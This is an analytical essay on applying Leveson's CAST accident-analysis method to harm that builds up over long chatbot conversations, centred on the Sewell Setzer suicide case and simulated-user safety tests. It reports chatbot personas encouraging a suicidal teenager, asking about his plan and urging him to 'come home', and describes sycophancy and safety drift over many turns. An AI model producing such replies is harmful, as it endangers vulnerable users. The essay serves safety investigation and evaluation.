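# Accident analysis when harm builds up over long chatbot conversations

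## Event chains, control structures and the CAST method

Accident analysis is the work of finding out how a loss happened so that people can prevent the next one. The field grew up around factories, chemical plants and aircraft, and investigators usually begin by putting events in order of time, up to the explosion or crash. This approach is hard to apply to some losses involving chatbots. Some people have died by suicide or lost touch with reality after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, and some of these harms seem to have no triggering event, meaning a single event that was necessary for the harm and after which the harm was under way.

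Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued since at least 2004 that a chain of events is a poor explanation even for many industrial accidents. Her alternative is STAMP, a model of why accidents happen. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for applying STAMP to a past accident. She developed both for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. SEI's *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), a talk from Carnegie Mellon University, covers the work researchers have begun on applying CAST to AI incidents.

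A chatbot's context window is the text it takes into account when it writes a reply, including earlier turns of the conversation. The window has a maximum length, so in a very long conversation the oldest turns may drop out or remain only as a summary.

Memory is information that a chatbot product keeps from past conversations and feeds into new ones. A reply in a new conversation can therefore depend on something the user typed months earlier.

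Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user or flatter them. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust their models toward replies that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

### The event chain

An event chain explains an accident as a series of events, each causing the next. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson draws the chain as boxes, E1 to E5, joined by arrows. Each arrow means that the later event happens if and only if the earlier one did. The investigator then picks one event in the chain and names it the root cause.

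The stock example of an event chain is a steel tank, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) use in a handbook on hazard analysis. Moisture gets into the tank and corrodes it. The metal weakens, the tank ruptures at its operating pressure, and flying fragments damage equipment or injure people. Engineers can break the chain by coating the metal, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages or putting up a screen to catch the fragments. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, grants that this approach works well for purely physical failures.

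The strict definition doesn't quite fit even this example, because weak metal bursts a tank only under enough pressure. Analysts handle this by joining events with AND and OR, but Leveson and Thomas point out that this just produces several chains. Leveson gives smoking as a counterexample. Not everyone who smokes gets lung cancer and not everyone with lung cancer smoked, so under an if-and-only-if definition smoking does not cause lung cancer. Probably few practicing investigators hold the model in that form, and Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes it more loosely, as a sequence whose links are almost always direct and linear. Her main criticisms apply to the loose version too.

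One complaint about event chains is that their starting point is arbitrary. An investigator can always go back one event further, and may stop because the event looks familiar, because somebody could have corrected it, because there is no more information, or because the answer suits the organisation. In 1994 US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq. One event in the official report was that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency, and the report went no further back. An independent account went back one more step and found that the pilots were following orders, because the American commander had exempted helicopters from the rule.

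The analyst also chooses how to link the events. In 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, turned toward mountains. The pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon named Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which was the code for a different beacon. Both events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven ways to connect them, including pilot haste, a chart that did not match the computer, inadequate training and the lack of an international standard, and each one fully accounts for the sequence.

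Leveson's most serious complaint is that event chains leave out the decisions that make an accident likely. In December 1984 a pesticide ingredient escaped from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India and killed at least 2,000 people. Leveson describes the accident as a chain of six events, from a worker washing pipes without a safety disk in place to the wind carrying gas over the city. Both the company and the Indian government blamed the worker. But by then managers had switched off the refrigeration that was supposed to keep the chemical cold, raised the alarm threshold to match the warmer tanks, and stopped logging the temperature. No single decision made the plant dangerous. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off an accident sooner or later. Nobody can check this, though a similar leak the year before is some evidence for it.

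### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

STAMP is based on systems theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War for systems too complex to understand one part at a time. It treats safety as a result of how the parts interact, so a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. People or equipment must therefore keep the interactions within limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

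The basic unit of a control structure is a loop. A controller, such as a pilot, program, manager or regulator, acts on a controlled process to keep it within limits. The controller receives feedback on how the process has responded, and chooses its next action using its process model, which is what it believes about the present state of the process. For a program, "belief" is shorthand for stored values, such as whether an aircraft is on the ground. The limits are safety constraints, such as keeping two aircraft a minimum distance apart or keeping toxic chemicals inside the plant. When a constraint is broken, the system is in a hazard, a state that can lead to harm. The harm itself is called the loss. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard, even though they usually miss each other.

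Leveson's slides show how a process model goes wrong. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a very wet runway. Its software was designed to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, while the plane was in the air. It detected landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. Because the wheels were sliding on water, the software's process model still had the plane in the air, and the pilots could not get reverse thrust even though they knew they had landed. The plane ran off the end of the runway.

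In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and again the switches on the wheels did not register the landing. This time the pilots' model of the aircraft was wrong too. They assumed the thrust reversers were deploying and, running out of runway, applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the plane forward into a highway embankment. No component failed in either accident. In Moscow, the pilots and the automated controller both acted on a wrong model of the aircraft's state.

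Control loops are arranged in levels. Managers control the people who run a plant, a regulator controls the company, and legislatures and courts act on both the regulator and the company. Feedback travels back up through the levels. Leveson calls this arrangement the safety control structure, and counts insurance, culture and individual self-interest among its controls.

### Four types of unsafe control action

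An unsafe control action is a command or intervention that leads to a hazard. There are four types:

1. The controller does not provide an action that safety requires.
2. The controller provides an action that creates a hazard.
3. The controller provides an action too early, too late or out of order.
4. The controller stops an action too soon or applies it for too long.

Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* applies the four types to TCAS, a device on board aircraft that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too near. When two aircraft are closing on each other, TCAS might issue no instruction that would keep them apart (type 1), issue one that brings them closer (type 2), issue a sound one too late for the pilot to carry it out (type 3), or withdraw the instruction while the danger remains (type 4). Each fault implies a constraint on the design,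 for instance that TCAS must not withdraw an instruction before the conflict is over. The pilot is also a controller and gets a separate list, which includes breaking off the right manoeuvre too soon and holding it too long. The risk of holding it too long is presumably why the specification also tells pilots to return promptly to their assigned path once the threat has passed.

Whether an instruction to descend is safe depends on where the other aircraft is at that moment. To classify a control action, an analyst therefore needs to know its content, the state of the controlled process at the time, and a hazard to judge the action against.

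### The steps of CAST

*Engineering a Safer World* sets CAST out in nine steps:

1. Identify the system and the hazards involved in the loss.
2. Identify the safety constraints that go with those hazards.
3. Document the safety control structure: who was responsible for what, with which controls and what feedback.
4. Determine the proximate events that led to the loss.
5. Analyse the loss at the physical level, and why the physical controls did not prevent the hazard.
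6. Move up the control structure and find out how, and why, each level allowed inadequate control at the level below.
7. Examine communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Determine how the system and its controls changed over time, and whether the controls weakened.
9. Generate recommendations.

Step 4 produces the proximal event sequence, the list of events nearest the loss (the book calls it the proximal event chain). This step does not have to come fourth. Leveson says analysts need not finish one step before starting another, and in her own worked example she writes out the sequence first, before defining the system or its hazards.

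Leveson's *CAST Handbook* of 2019 regroups the work into five parts. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* summarises them: assemble basic information, model the safety control structure, analyse each of its components, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. Red Hat, a software company that recommends CAST for studying service outages, lists the same five parts in the same order. The event sequence now belongs to the first part, after the system, the loss, the hazards and the constraints, and the analyst must describe what happened "without conclusions and without blame." The fourth part includes change over time, safety culture and economics. In both versions, the analyst records the event sequence before explaining the loss.

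Most of the work goes into the individual controllers. For each one, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context that made its behaviour seem reasonable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* does this for Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 tried to take off at Lexington, Kentucky, from a runway too short for it. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew were on runway 26 but believed they were on runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from the cockpit, and construction had changed the taxi route without any change to the crew's chart. The air traffic controller, who was doing two jobs alone and was short of sleep, also believed they had gone to runway 22. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline's procedures did not pass it on to the crew. An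 investigation that stopped at the crew's error would have left later crews with the same outdated chart.

Evidence that CAST does better than ordinary investigation is encouraging but weak. In *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who then applied it to two real events in groups of two to five. The participants reported that most of their findings were missing from the official reports on those events. However, they had an expert facilitator available and judged their own results. The study also did not test whether their recommendations would have prevented anything.

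### What the sequence holds: Citichem

Leveson demonstrates CAST on an accident at Citichem, a chemical plant that a training company invented for accident investigators. The plant makes K34, a toxic chemical that reacts violently with water. Water gets into a storage tank, a cloud of gas escapes, and more than four hundred people die in the neighbouring city.

Her proximal event sequence has 26 entries. Rain gets into tank 701, and presumably into the spare tank, 702, while their unit stands idle. A large order arrives and the plant restarts the unit. Staff find a little water in 701, and someone gives an order to make sure the tank is dry. The level gauge on 701 reads too high, so maintenance replaces its transmitter with the one from 702. Pressure and temperature climb, the tank vibrates, and a sample turns out to contain water. Operators dump the contents into 702, where the reaction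 runs away. An emergency relief valve jams and, in event 18, the gas escapes. The remaining eight events cover the response: an alarm sounds, people faint outside the fence, police evacuate a school, traffic blocks the only road, the hospital cannot keep up, and medical teams arrive by air.

The list mixes weather, instrument readings, orders and physical reactions, in the order they happened. Its opening event is an inference. Leveson says later in the chapter that rain is only the most likely source of the water, and that no one can establish this for certain. No one can know, either, whether the worker who dried the tank missed some water or more came in afterwards.

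Leveson writes that the list "provides a superficial analysis of what happened." She finds the reasons only by working up through the control structure. The maintenance worker was on a fourteen-hour day and thought the water was condensation. His manager, short of staff and time, accepted that and did not tell the plant manager about the water. The operations manager had not heard about it either. He took the transmitter from 702 because the plant had no spare and a new one was two weeks away, and he thought 702 was empty and unlikely to be needed. The plant manager judged the risks acceptable and did not connect a run of recent incidents with shrinking safety margins. People learned of problems through chance meetings. Very little of this could be listed as an event, because most of it consists of beliefs, pressures and missing communication channels that lasted for days or years.

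Leveson still requires the sequence, because without the basic events an analyst cannot understand the physical process that produced the loss. The sequence also helps the analyst decide what to ask first. Event 7, the transmitter moving from one tank to the other, takes up a single line, but it raises questions about the stock of spare parts, the plant's rules on disabling safety equipment, and whether anyone had to assess the risk before making the switch.

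## Why these harms resist a chain of events

An analyst could trace the consequences of Event 7 at Citichem because it was a single act, in which one person moved one part on one day. The court papers on the death of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Orlando, Florida, describe more than ten months of conversation with chatbots but only a handful of events like that.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

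Character.AI is an app for chatting with "characters", chatbots that play a fictional person, a celebrity or a role such as interviewer. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in November 2021. According to the original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Sewell began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany.

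By May or June he had become withdrawn, spent more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. By August he was tired and disengaged at school, which cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, using a card meant for school vending machine snacks. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices, and at least once he set up a new account on his mother's computer. In November and December he saw a therapist five times. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and advised less social media, but did not know about Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his relationship with the character only after his death, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits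 over user suicides*.

Some of the conversations were sexual, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. At least once he told the Daenerys character that he was thinking about suicide, and the character kept returning to the subject. In the same conversation it asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubt, it replied that this was no reason not to go ahead. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, and that when they were apart both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy."

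On Friday 23 February 2024 he talked back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that he could not stop thinking about Dany. He seemed to his mother to be coping, but he was trying to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. On Wednesday 28 February he found the phone and wrote to the character, promising to come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it replied "please do", with a term of endearment. He died by suicide that evening.

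Nearly all of this comes from the family's side. The chat logs are also imperfect evidence, because users could edit a character's replies and some replies in his account are labeled "edited". Even the last minutes are uncertain. The complaint puts the final reply seconds before the fatal injury, while Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that she found him minutes after it.

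### The lawsuit

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She says she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on legal grounds. They argued that the characters' replies were speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive, and that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. They also denied owing Sewell any duty, because they had no special relationship with him. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In a later motion, Shazeer argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over him. A court could accept all these arguments without deciding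 what caused the death.

In a May 2025 order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, the judge declined to hold at that stage that the characters' output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. She also held that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She dismissed only one of Garcia's claims against the remaining defendants, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order contains no findings about what happened.

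The parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026. Duffy reported for CNN that it covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties ninety days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. By October Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), was worried about users' privacy if someone bought the business. The dismissal came before trial, so no jury weighed the evidence on causation.

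### The argument against a chain

Cases like this one suggest an argument against explaining such harms as a chain of events:

1. An event chain consists of separate events, each of which brings about the next.
2. In these cases no single message is necessary for the harm, and none is sufficient for it.
3. What changes is a person's state, over weeks or months.
4. So there is no link that anyone could have removed to prevent the harm.

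Clinicians' observations support the second and third steps. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and four co-authors (2026) argue that risk often arises "not at a single tipping point" but through effects that accumulate over a long dialogue. Their examples include Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The article is an opinion piece about how to test chatbots, based on reported cases and clinical experience, and they call for data on how common the pattern is.

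We can accept much of this and still find that the argument, as it stands, claims too much.

### A long process as a single event

Event chains have always allowed for slow processes. Corrosion takes years, and in the steel-tank example it fills one box. An investigator could likewise write "boy becomes dependent on chatbot, April 2023 to February 2024" in a single box. The events in a chain can be long, but an investigator must be able to tell them apart and put them in order, and each must act on the next and not the other way round.

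Corrosion passes this test. Damp air corrodes steel, but the corrosion does not make the air damper. An engineer can also measure the thickness of the tank's wall at any time and calculate the pressure that will burst it.

Leveson lists the assumptions people make when they split an accident into separate events, and one is that the events are not subject to feedback loops. Sewell's dependence does not fit that assumption. By his family's account, he lost sleep because of the app, the lack of sleep deepened his depression and hurt his schoolwork, and he wanted to do nothing that took him away from the app. Each of these problems likely also sent him back to it. Treating the whole period as one event avoids breaking the assumption but leaves the loop unexplained. The result is a fair summary of what happened, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know where to intervene.

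### Was the last exchange the trigger?

The exchange on the last evening is the closest thing in the record to a triggering event. In a September 2025 filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers described a message that Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died as the most significant evidence to date of a causal link. The message is redacted in the public copy of the filing. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read it because the company claims it as a trade secret.

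The reply he received is almost harmless when read by itself, since any character might answer "please do" to someone who offers to come home. It was dangerous because of what he and the character had come to mean by such words. In an earlier conversation, he had promised to keep living and to keep trying to get back to her so that they could be together. The same reply would probably have done nothing to a stranger, so it was not sufficient on its own to cause the harm.

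It is harder to say whether the character's reply was necessary for his death, and the second step of the argument is weak here. A different reply that evening, one that dropped the role and pointed him to a person who could help, might have saved his life. Research on crisis lines, which Morrin and co-authors cite, finds that people often improve during supported contact. But he had spoken of suicide before, he had been trying for days to get back to the app, and he had already promised to come home when the character replied. Nobody can know whether a different reply would have saved him.

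Part of the difficulty is that "removing" a message can mean several things. A chatbot answers nearly everything a user types, so the realistic alternative to a bad reply is a different reply. A reply that led him to help could have prevented the death, while an error message might have changed nothing or made him more desperate. An investigator has to specify what would have replaced the last reply before asking whether the harm depended on it.

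A firmer objection to calling it the trigger is that a triggering event also has to set the harm in motion, and by the last evening the harm had been in motion for a long time. The event with the best claim to be necessary is his first use of the app, since without it there would have been no conversations. But opening the app did not set his death in motion. The plaintiffs' own figure is that nearly two million people a day were using Character.AI by 2023, and as far as anyone knows the great majority came to no comparable harm.

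The reply about his plan was different because it was unsafe by any standard. But he lived for a period after it, and the complaint does not say how long. An investigator can judge that reply unsafe without having found the event that explains the death.

### A user who may already have been ill

Another objection is that the boy may already have been unwell when he started using the chatbot. Garcia's lawyers describe an intelligent, athletic, well-behaved child whose mental health declined soon after he started using the app, and the diagnoses came about seven months into his use of it. But the lawyers had an interest in presenting events in that order, and depression can begin before anyone notices. A teenager who is becoming depressed may withdraw, sleep badly and turn to a chatbot for company, so the illness may have caused some of his use. The public record does not establish whether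 he was ill before he started using the app.

In other cases there is no doubt. Morrin and co-authors mention a 25-year-old man, previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, who died in April 2025. ChatGPT had told him that it was a woman OpenAI had killed and that he should be angry.

Even if Sewell was vulnerable from the start, the chatbot could still have played a part. A corroded tank bursts at a pressure that a sound tank would hold, and both the corrosion and the pressure cause the burst. Leveson describes people wrongly ruling out a cause in a similar way after the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, crashed twice within five months. They argued that the plane's design flaws could not be the cause because other pilots had overcome them before the crashes. Those earlier flights show only that the flaws were not sufficient to cause a crash.

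A user can also become more vulnerable as the conversations continue. If months of isolation and lost sleep helped to bring on the condition that the therapist diagnosed, then by January that condition was making him easier to harm. It would be both an effect of the earlier conversations and a vulnerability to the later ones, which a one-directional chain of events cannot easily represent. Garcia's lawyers make a similar claim in the complaint, alleging that the app caused his depression and suicidal thoughts and then made them worse.

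### A death has a date

This death is an event with a date and time. Any accident analysis needs it because it fixes the end of the sequence, but it does not establish which events came before.

The complaint gives exact dates for the first use of the app, the trouble with the teacher, the loss of the phone and the final messages. It is vague about when Sewell himself changed, using phrases like "by May or June 2023", "in or around late 2023" and "on at least one occasion". His lawyers had every reason to be precise if they could, but nobody becomes withdrawn at a particular hour. This vagueness is the best evidence for the third step of the argument.

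STAMP already distinguishes losses from hazards. The loss happened on one evening. The hazard was a suicidal child confiding in a chatbot on a platform that, according to Garcia, had no mechanism to protect him or alert an adult. That hazard had no clear beginning, whereas when two aircraft come too close, a radar record will show when the hazard started, usually to within seconds.

Some harms involve no loss that can be dated. Morrin and co-authors list compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention narrowing to the chatbot, all of which can happen without any message that a reviewer would mark as unsafe. It is also hard to say on what day an odd conviction became a delusion.

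The effect of each message depended on the reader's state at the time, which the log does not record. This makes it hard to reconstruct that state from a list of small events, one per message, though a long enough list might capture it in principle. Two people can type much the same words, according to the same paper, while one is settled and the other is agitated, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

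### No triggering event, but still a cause

The fourth step is the one people are most likely to misuse. It is easy to treat "no message triggered the death" as if it meant "the messages did not cause the death", and a company in court would have good reason to do so.

Leveson uses smoking to show that the event-chain model captures only direct causes and leaves out indirect ones. Smoking plainly causes lung cancer, but it does not count as a cause under the if-and-only-if definition, so the definition must be wrong.

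Her example can be taken further. Twenty cigarettes a day for forty years comes to about 290,000 cigarettes. A smoker who falls ill after that could have skipped any one of them and would almost certainly have fallen ill anyway, and no doctor can name the cigarette that caused the illness. The habit may well be the cause, even though there was no triggering event. When a candidate wins an election by a thousand votes, the ballots together decide the result, though no single ballot does. In the same way, a harm can depend on a large body of messages without depending on any one of them.

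Discussions of these cases tend to confuse causes, triggers and prior vulnerabilities. A cause is anything without which the harm would have been less likely. A trigger is one kind of cause, a single event that the harm depended on and that set it in motion. A prior vulnerability is a condition the person had before the first conversation that made the same conversations more likely to harm them. A case can have causes but no trigger, and finding a vulnerability does not rule out other causes.

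Scientists know that smoking causes lung cancer because they have compared very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers over decades. The evidence on chatbots and suicide is much weaker. Morrin and co-authors cite surveys in which heavier use may go along with worse mental health, and they ask for studies that would replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". Evidence about populations also can't settle individual cases, since some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway. The smoking example therefore shows that harm can have a cause without having a trigger, but it adds no evidence that Character.AI caused this particular death. The evidence for that is the timing of his decline, his journal, his efforts to get back to the app and his last messages. It is substantial, but it comes from one side, and because of the settlement it was never tested at trial.

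The fourth step also goes wrong in a second way. It moves from messages to links in general, but the messages were not the only things that someone could have changed. Garcia claimed that if she had known the dangers of the app she would have kept her son off it. Her lawyers listed design changes that the company could have made:

- characters that do not say "I"
- more prominent disclaimers
- adequate warnings
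- no marketing of the app as safe for children as young as twelve
- explicit material for adults only

Each of these is a standing condition that would have affected every conversation, not an event in the last week or year of Sewell's life. The judge, again taking the allegations as true, reasoned similarly. She wrote that conversations may have been what finally harmed him, but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

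An accident analysis should look for any conditions whose removal would have prevented the harm, because there may be no single message whose removal would have done so.

### What this does to root-cause analysis and to CAST

The form of root-cause analysis that Leveson criticizes looks for the root cause and contributory causes among the events in a chain. That is a serious problem here because a chain is easy to write. A boy talks back to a teacher, his parents take his phone, he finds it after searching for five days, he writes to the chatbot character, the character replies, and he dies. All of these events happened, and most have an exact date.

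An investigator who had to pick one event as the root cause would have only poor candidates. The earliest event is a quarrel in a classroom. The most deliberate human act is a decision by two parents who were trying to help and who, like the therapist, did not know what their son was doing on his phone. The last event before the death is the chatbot's final reply. If that is the root cause, the obvious remedy is a filter that stops characters from encouraging users to "come home". A company could install that filter quickly, but it would fail when the next child used a different phrase.

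Leveson uses the management scholar John Carroll's phrase "root cause seduction" for the wish to find a root cause. Having one gives people an illusion of control, so they settle on a convenient one and treat the symptom. She quotes the head of Boeing, who said after the 737 MAX crashes that accidents always involve a chain of events and that a software fix could break this one. She agrees that the software needed fixing, but objects that the fix did not address why Boeing had designed the system that way, under what commercial pressure, and how the regulator had come to approve it.

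CAST has much less trouble with these harms, because an analyst using it doesn't expect the sequence of events to explain the accident. Leveson locates the cause in "why the events occurred". For Sewell, that means asking why the therapist was treating a social media problem, why his parents had no way of knowing what the app was, why the app stores listed it as suitable for ages twelve and up until the summer of 2024, and what the company could see of conversations like his. Most of the answers are conditions that lasted for months or years, like the staffing and the missing communication channels at Citichem, and a CAST analysis can include them.

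Leveson's method does not avoid the chain of events entirely, because it still requires a proximal event sequence, and it does not say how far back "proximal" goes. This hardly mattered at Citichem, where the rain, the restart and the leak formed one short sequence, but it matters a great deal in Sewell's case. An analyst who starts on 23 February 2024 will begin with the phone and the family. One who starts on 14 April 2023 will begin with a fourteen-year-old opening an app that nobody around him understood, and will then have to account for more than ten months in which something happened almost every day but hardly any of it was a distinct event.

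## Drift, repeated chance and accumulation

Ten months of daily conversation can harm someone in at least three ways. Each reply may carry the same small risk, so that a user who reads enough replies eventually gets a dangerous one. The risk may rise as a conversation gets longer. Or the replies may stay much the same while the user's condition worsens. All three look from outside like harm that follows heavy use, but each needs a different remedy, and an event chain can explain some of them better than others.

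### Repeated chance

Suppose each reply has a one in a thousand chance of being bad, whatever came before it. The chance of getting n replies without a bad one is then 0.999 to the power n. For 2,000 replies, or about seven a day for ten months, that is 14%, so the user has an 86% chance of getting at least one bad reply and will get two on average. After 200 replies, the chance of at least one is only 18%. Harm becomes more likely the longer someone uses the chatbot, even though every reply is equally safe.

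These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that every user faces the same risk. If nine users in ten faced no risk and the tenth had a 1% chance of a bad reply each time, the average would still be one in a thousand. But only about 10% of users would ever get a bad reply, and they would get about twenty each. A company that knows only its average failure rate can't tell how many users are at risk.

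Published failure rates are far higher, because researchers measure them on scenarios chosen for being dangerous. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm and ran them with four language models. Another model, which rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, judged that 37% of about 140,000 replies made the situation worse. At that rate, the chance of at least one bad reply in five would be 90%. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had nine simulated people talk to the companion app Replika. They classed 15.2% of its 1,674 replies as harmful overall, and 62.5% in one scenario about eating disorders. Bad replies evidently cluster, so a calculation that uses one rate for everybody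 will be wrong for most people. Neither overall rate can show whether the risk changes during a conversation.

### Drift

Drift is a series of small changes in the user's or the chatbot's behaviour, all in the same direction, over many turns. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. When a chatbot drifts toward worse replies, the risk per turn rises as the conversation goes on.

If the risk of a bad reply starts at 0.01% and climbs evenly to 0.19% by reply 2,000, the average is still one in a thousand and the chance of at least one bad reply is still 86%, but the bad replies tend to come later. On average, about 42% of them fall in the last 500 replies and 8% in the first 500, compared with 25% in each under constant risk. One person's log would contain only about two bad replies, too few to show the difference reliably.

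The user can drift too. If someone's messages become more desperate, the chatbot may give worse replies even though it would have answered the same messages just as badly on the first day. Counting bad replies only by their position in the conversation will show the same rising curve as drift in the chatbot.

### Accumulation

In accumulation, the user's state worsens even if the replies do not. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. every night to talk to a chatbot loses sleep however good the replies are. An analyst could read every reply and find the later ones no worse than the earlier ones.

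Whether small effects add up depends on how much of each one lasts. If each day's conversation adds one unit of harm and a fixed fraction k of the total survives until the next day, the total levels off at 1/(1−k). It approaches two units if half survives and ten if 90% survives, and it grows without limit if nothing fades. The same use could therefore do little harm to someone who recovers between sessions and severe harm to someone who doesn't.

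### What an event chain can still explain

Event-chain analysis works best for harm from repeated chance. If one reply did serious damage, an investigator can date it, quote it and draw arrows from it to later events. In Sewell Setzer's case, the chatbot's reply to his doubts about his plan would be a candidate. But blocking that reply doesn't change the one-in-a-thousand risk, and the next user can get a different bad reply. Prevention means lowering the rate of bad replies or the total number of replies, which an event chain doesn't show because neither is an event.

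A chain of events can explain how drift ends better than how it develops. It can include the bad reply, and it can even treat "the conversation grows to 1,000 messages" as one long event, as it does with corrosion. That is fair if length alone weakens the chatbot, but not if the user's messages and the chatbot's replies keep changing each other. If length is the problem, the remedy would be to shorten conversations or restore the safeguards partway through. Starting a new conversation empties the context window, though memory may bring some of the old material back.

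When harm accumulates, the chain of events has almost nothing in it between the first use and the loss. An investigator could add dated signs of decline, such as a bad school report, but those measure the process and did not cause it. The remedy is to reduce total use, or to protect the sleep and time with other people that chatbot use displaces, even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of the replies.

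### What data would tell them apart

Separating repeated chance from drift takes complete logs from many people, with a rating for every reply and its position in the conversation. Even that may not be enough, because people who send 2,000 messages differ from people who stop at 20. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from users who reported psychological harm. Romantic messages, and messages treating the chatbot as sentient, were much more common in the longer conversations. Safeguards may have weakened as the conversations grew longer, but people who fall in love with a chatbot also have a reason to keep talking to it.

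An experiment can test for drift by holding the user's message fixed and changing only the text before it. If the replies get worse as that text gets longer, the chatbot has drifted.

Chat logs don't contain the data needed to detect accumulation. Researchers need to repeatedly measure users' sleep, mood, time with other people and how firmly they hold an odd belief, and compare them with a group randomly assigned to use the chatbot less or not at all.

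### Tests with simulated users

Most of the evidence on drift comes from tests in which one language model plays the user and another plays the chatbot. For their test, SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to take a risk. They ran each of the thirty combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three chatbots on fifty invented patients. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, modelled users on 1,166 people who had each posted at least a hundred times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues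 (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with two versions of ChatGPT and, like the other three studies, used no human users.

| Test | Who played the user | Maximum length | Who rated the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 turns | Claude models, with 27 clinicians rating a sample |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 20 turns | GPT-5.2, with a manual check of a sample |
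| Shimgekar and colleagues | GPT-5-nano, imitating real posts | 34 turns (50 in one check) | A classifier trained on Reddit posts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 20 turns | Two research assistants, and GPT-5 |

In SIM-VAIL, the judge scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose with the turn number, and rose fastest when the simulated user was prone to mania or psychosis. The researchers then sorted the conversations into four groups by how their scores changed, and only one group showed the gradual climb that people usually mean by drift. In the second, scores jumped just after the first turn and stayed high. In the third they rose and then recovered, and in the fourth they stayed low throughout. Scores also differed a great deal between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, and Grok 4 scored worst.

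Cheng and colleagues measured how many turns a chatbot took to first cross a boundary, most often by promising that everything would certainly be fine. Their judge ended the conversation as soon as this happened. The chatbot crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations with patients who followed a script, on average at turn 9.21, and in 88% with patients who adapted to each reply, on average at turn 4.64.

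A constant risk per turn would produce something similar to the scripted result, even without drift. At about 10% per turn, 87% of conversations would fail within twenty turns, and those failures would come at about turn 7 on average. The scripted patients took somewhat longer, as they would if the risk were rising, but some delay was built into the script, which opened with everyday complaints and saved the hardest requests for later. The adaptive patients succeeded sooner than a constant risk predicts. In their conversations, the risk must have been highest near the start and lower for the chatbots that had held out so far, whereas drift would make the risk rise as a conversation went on.

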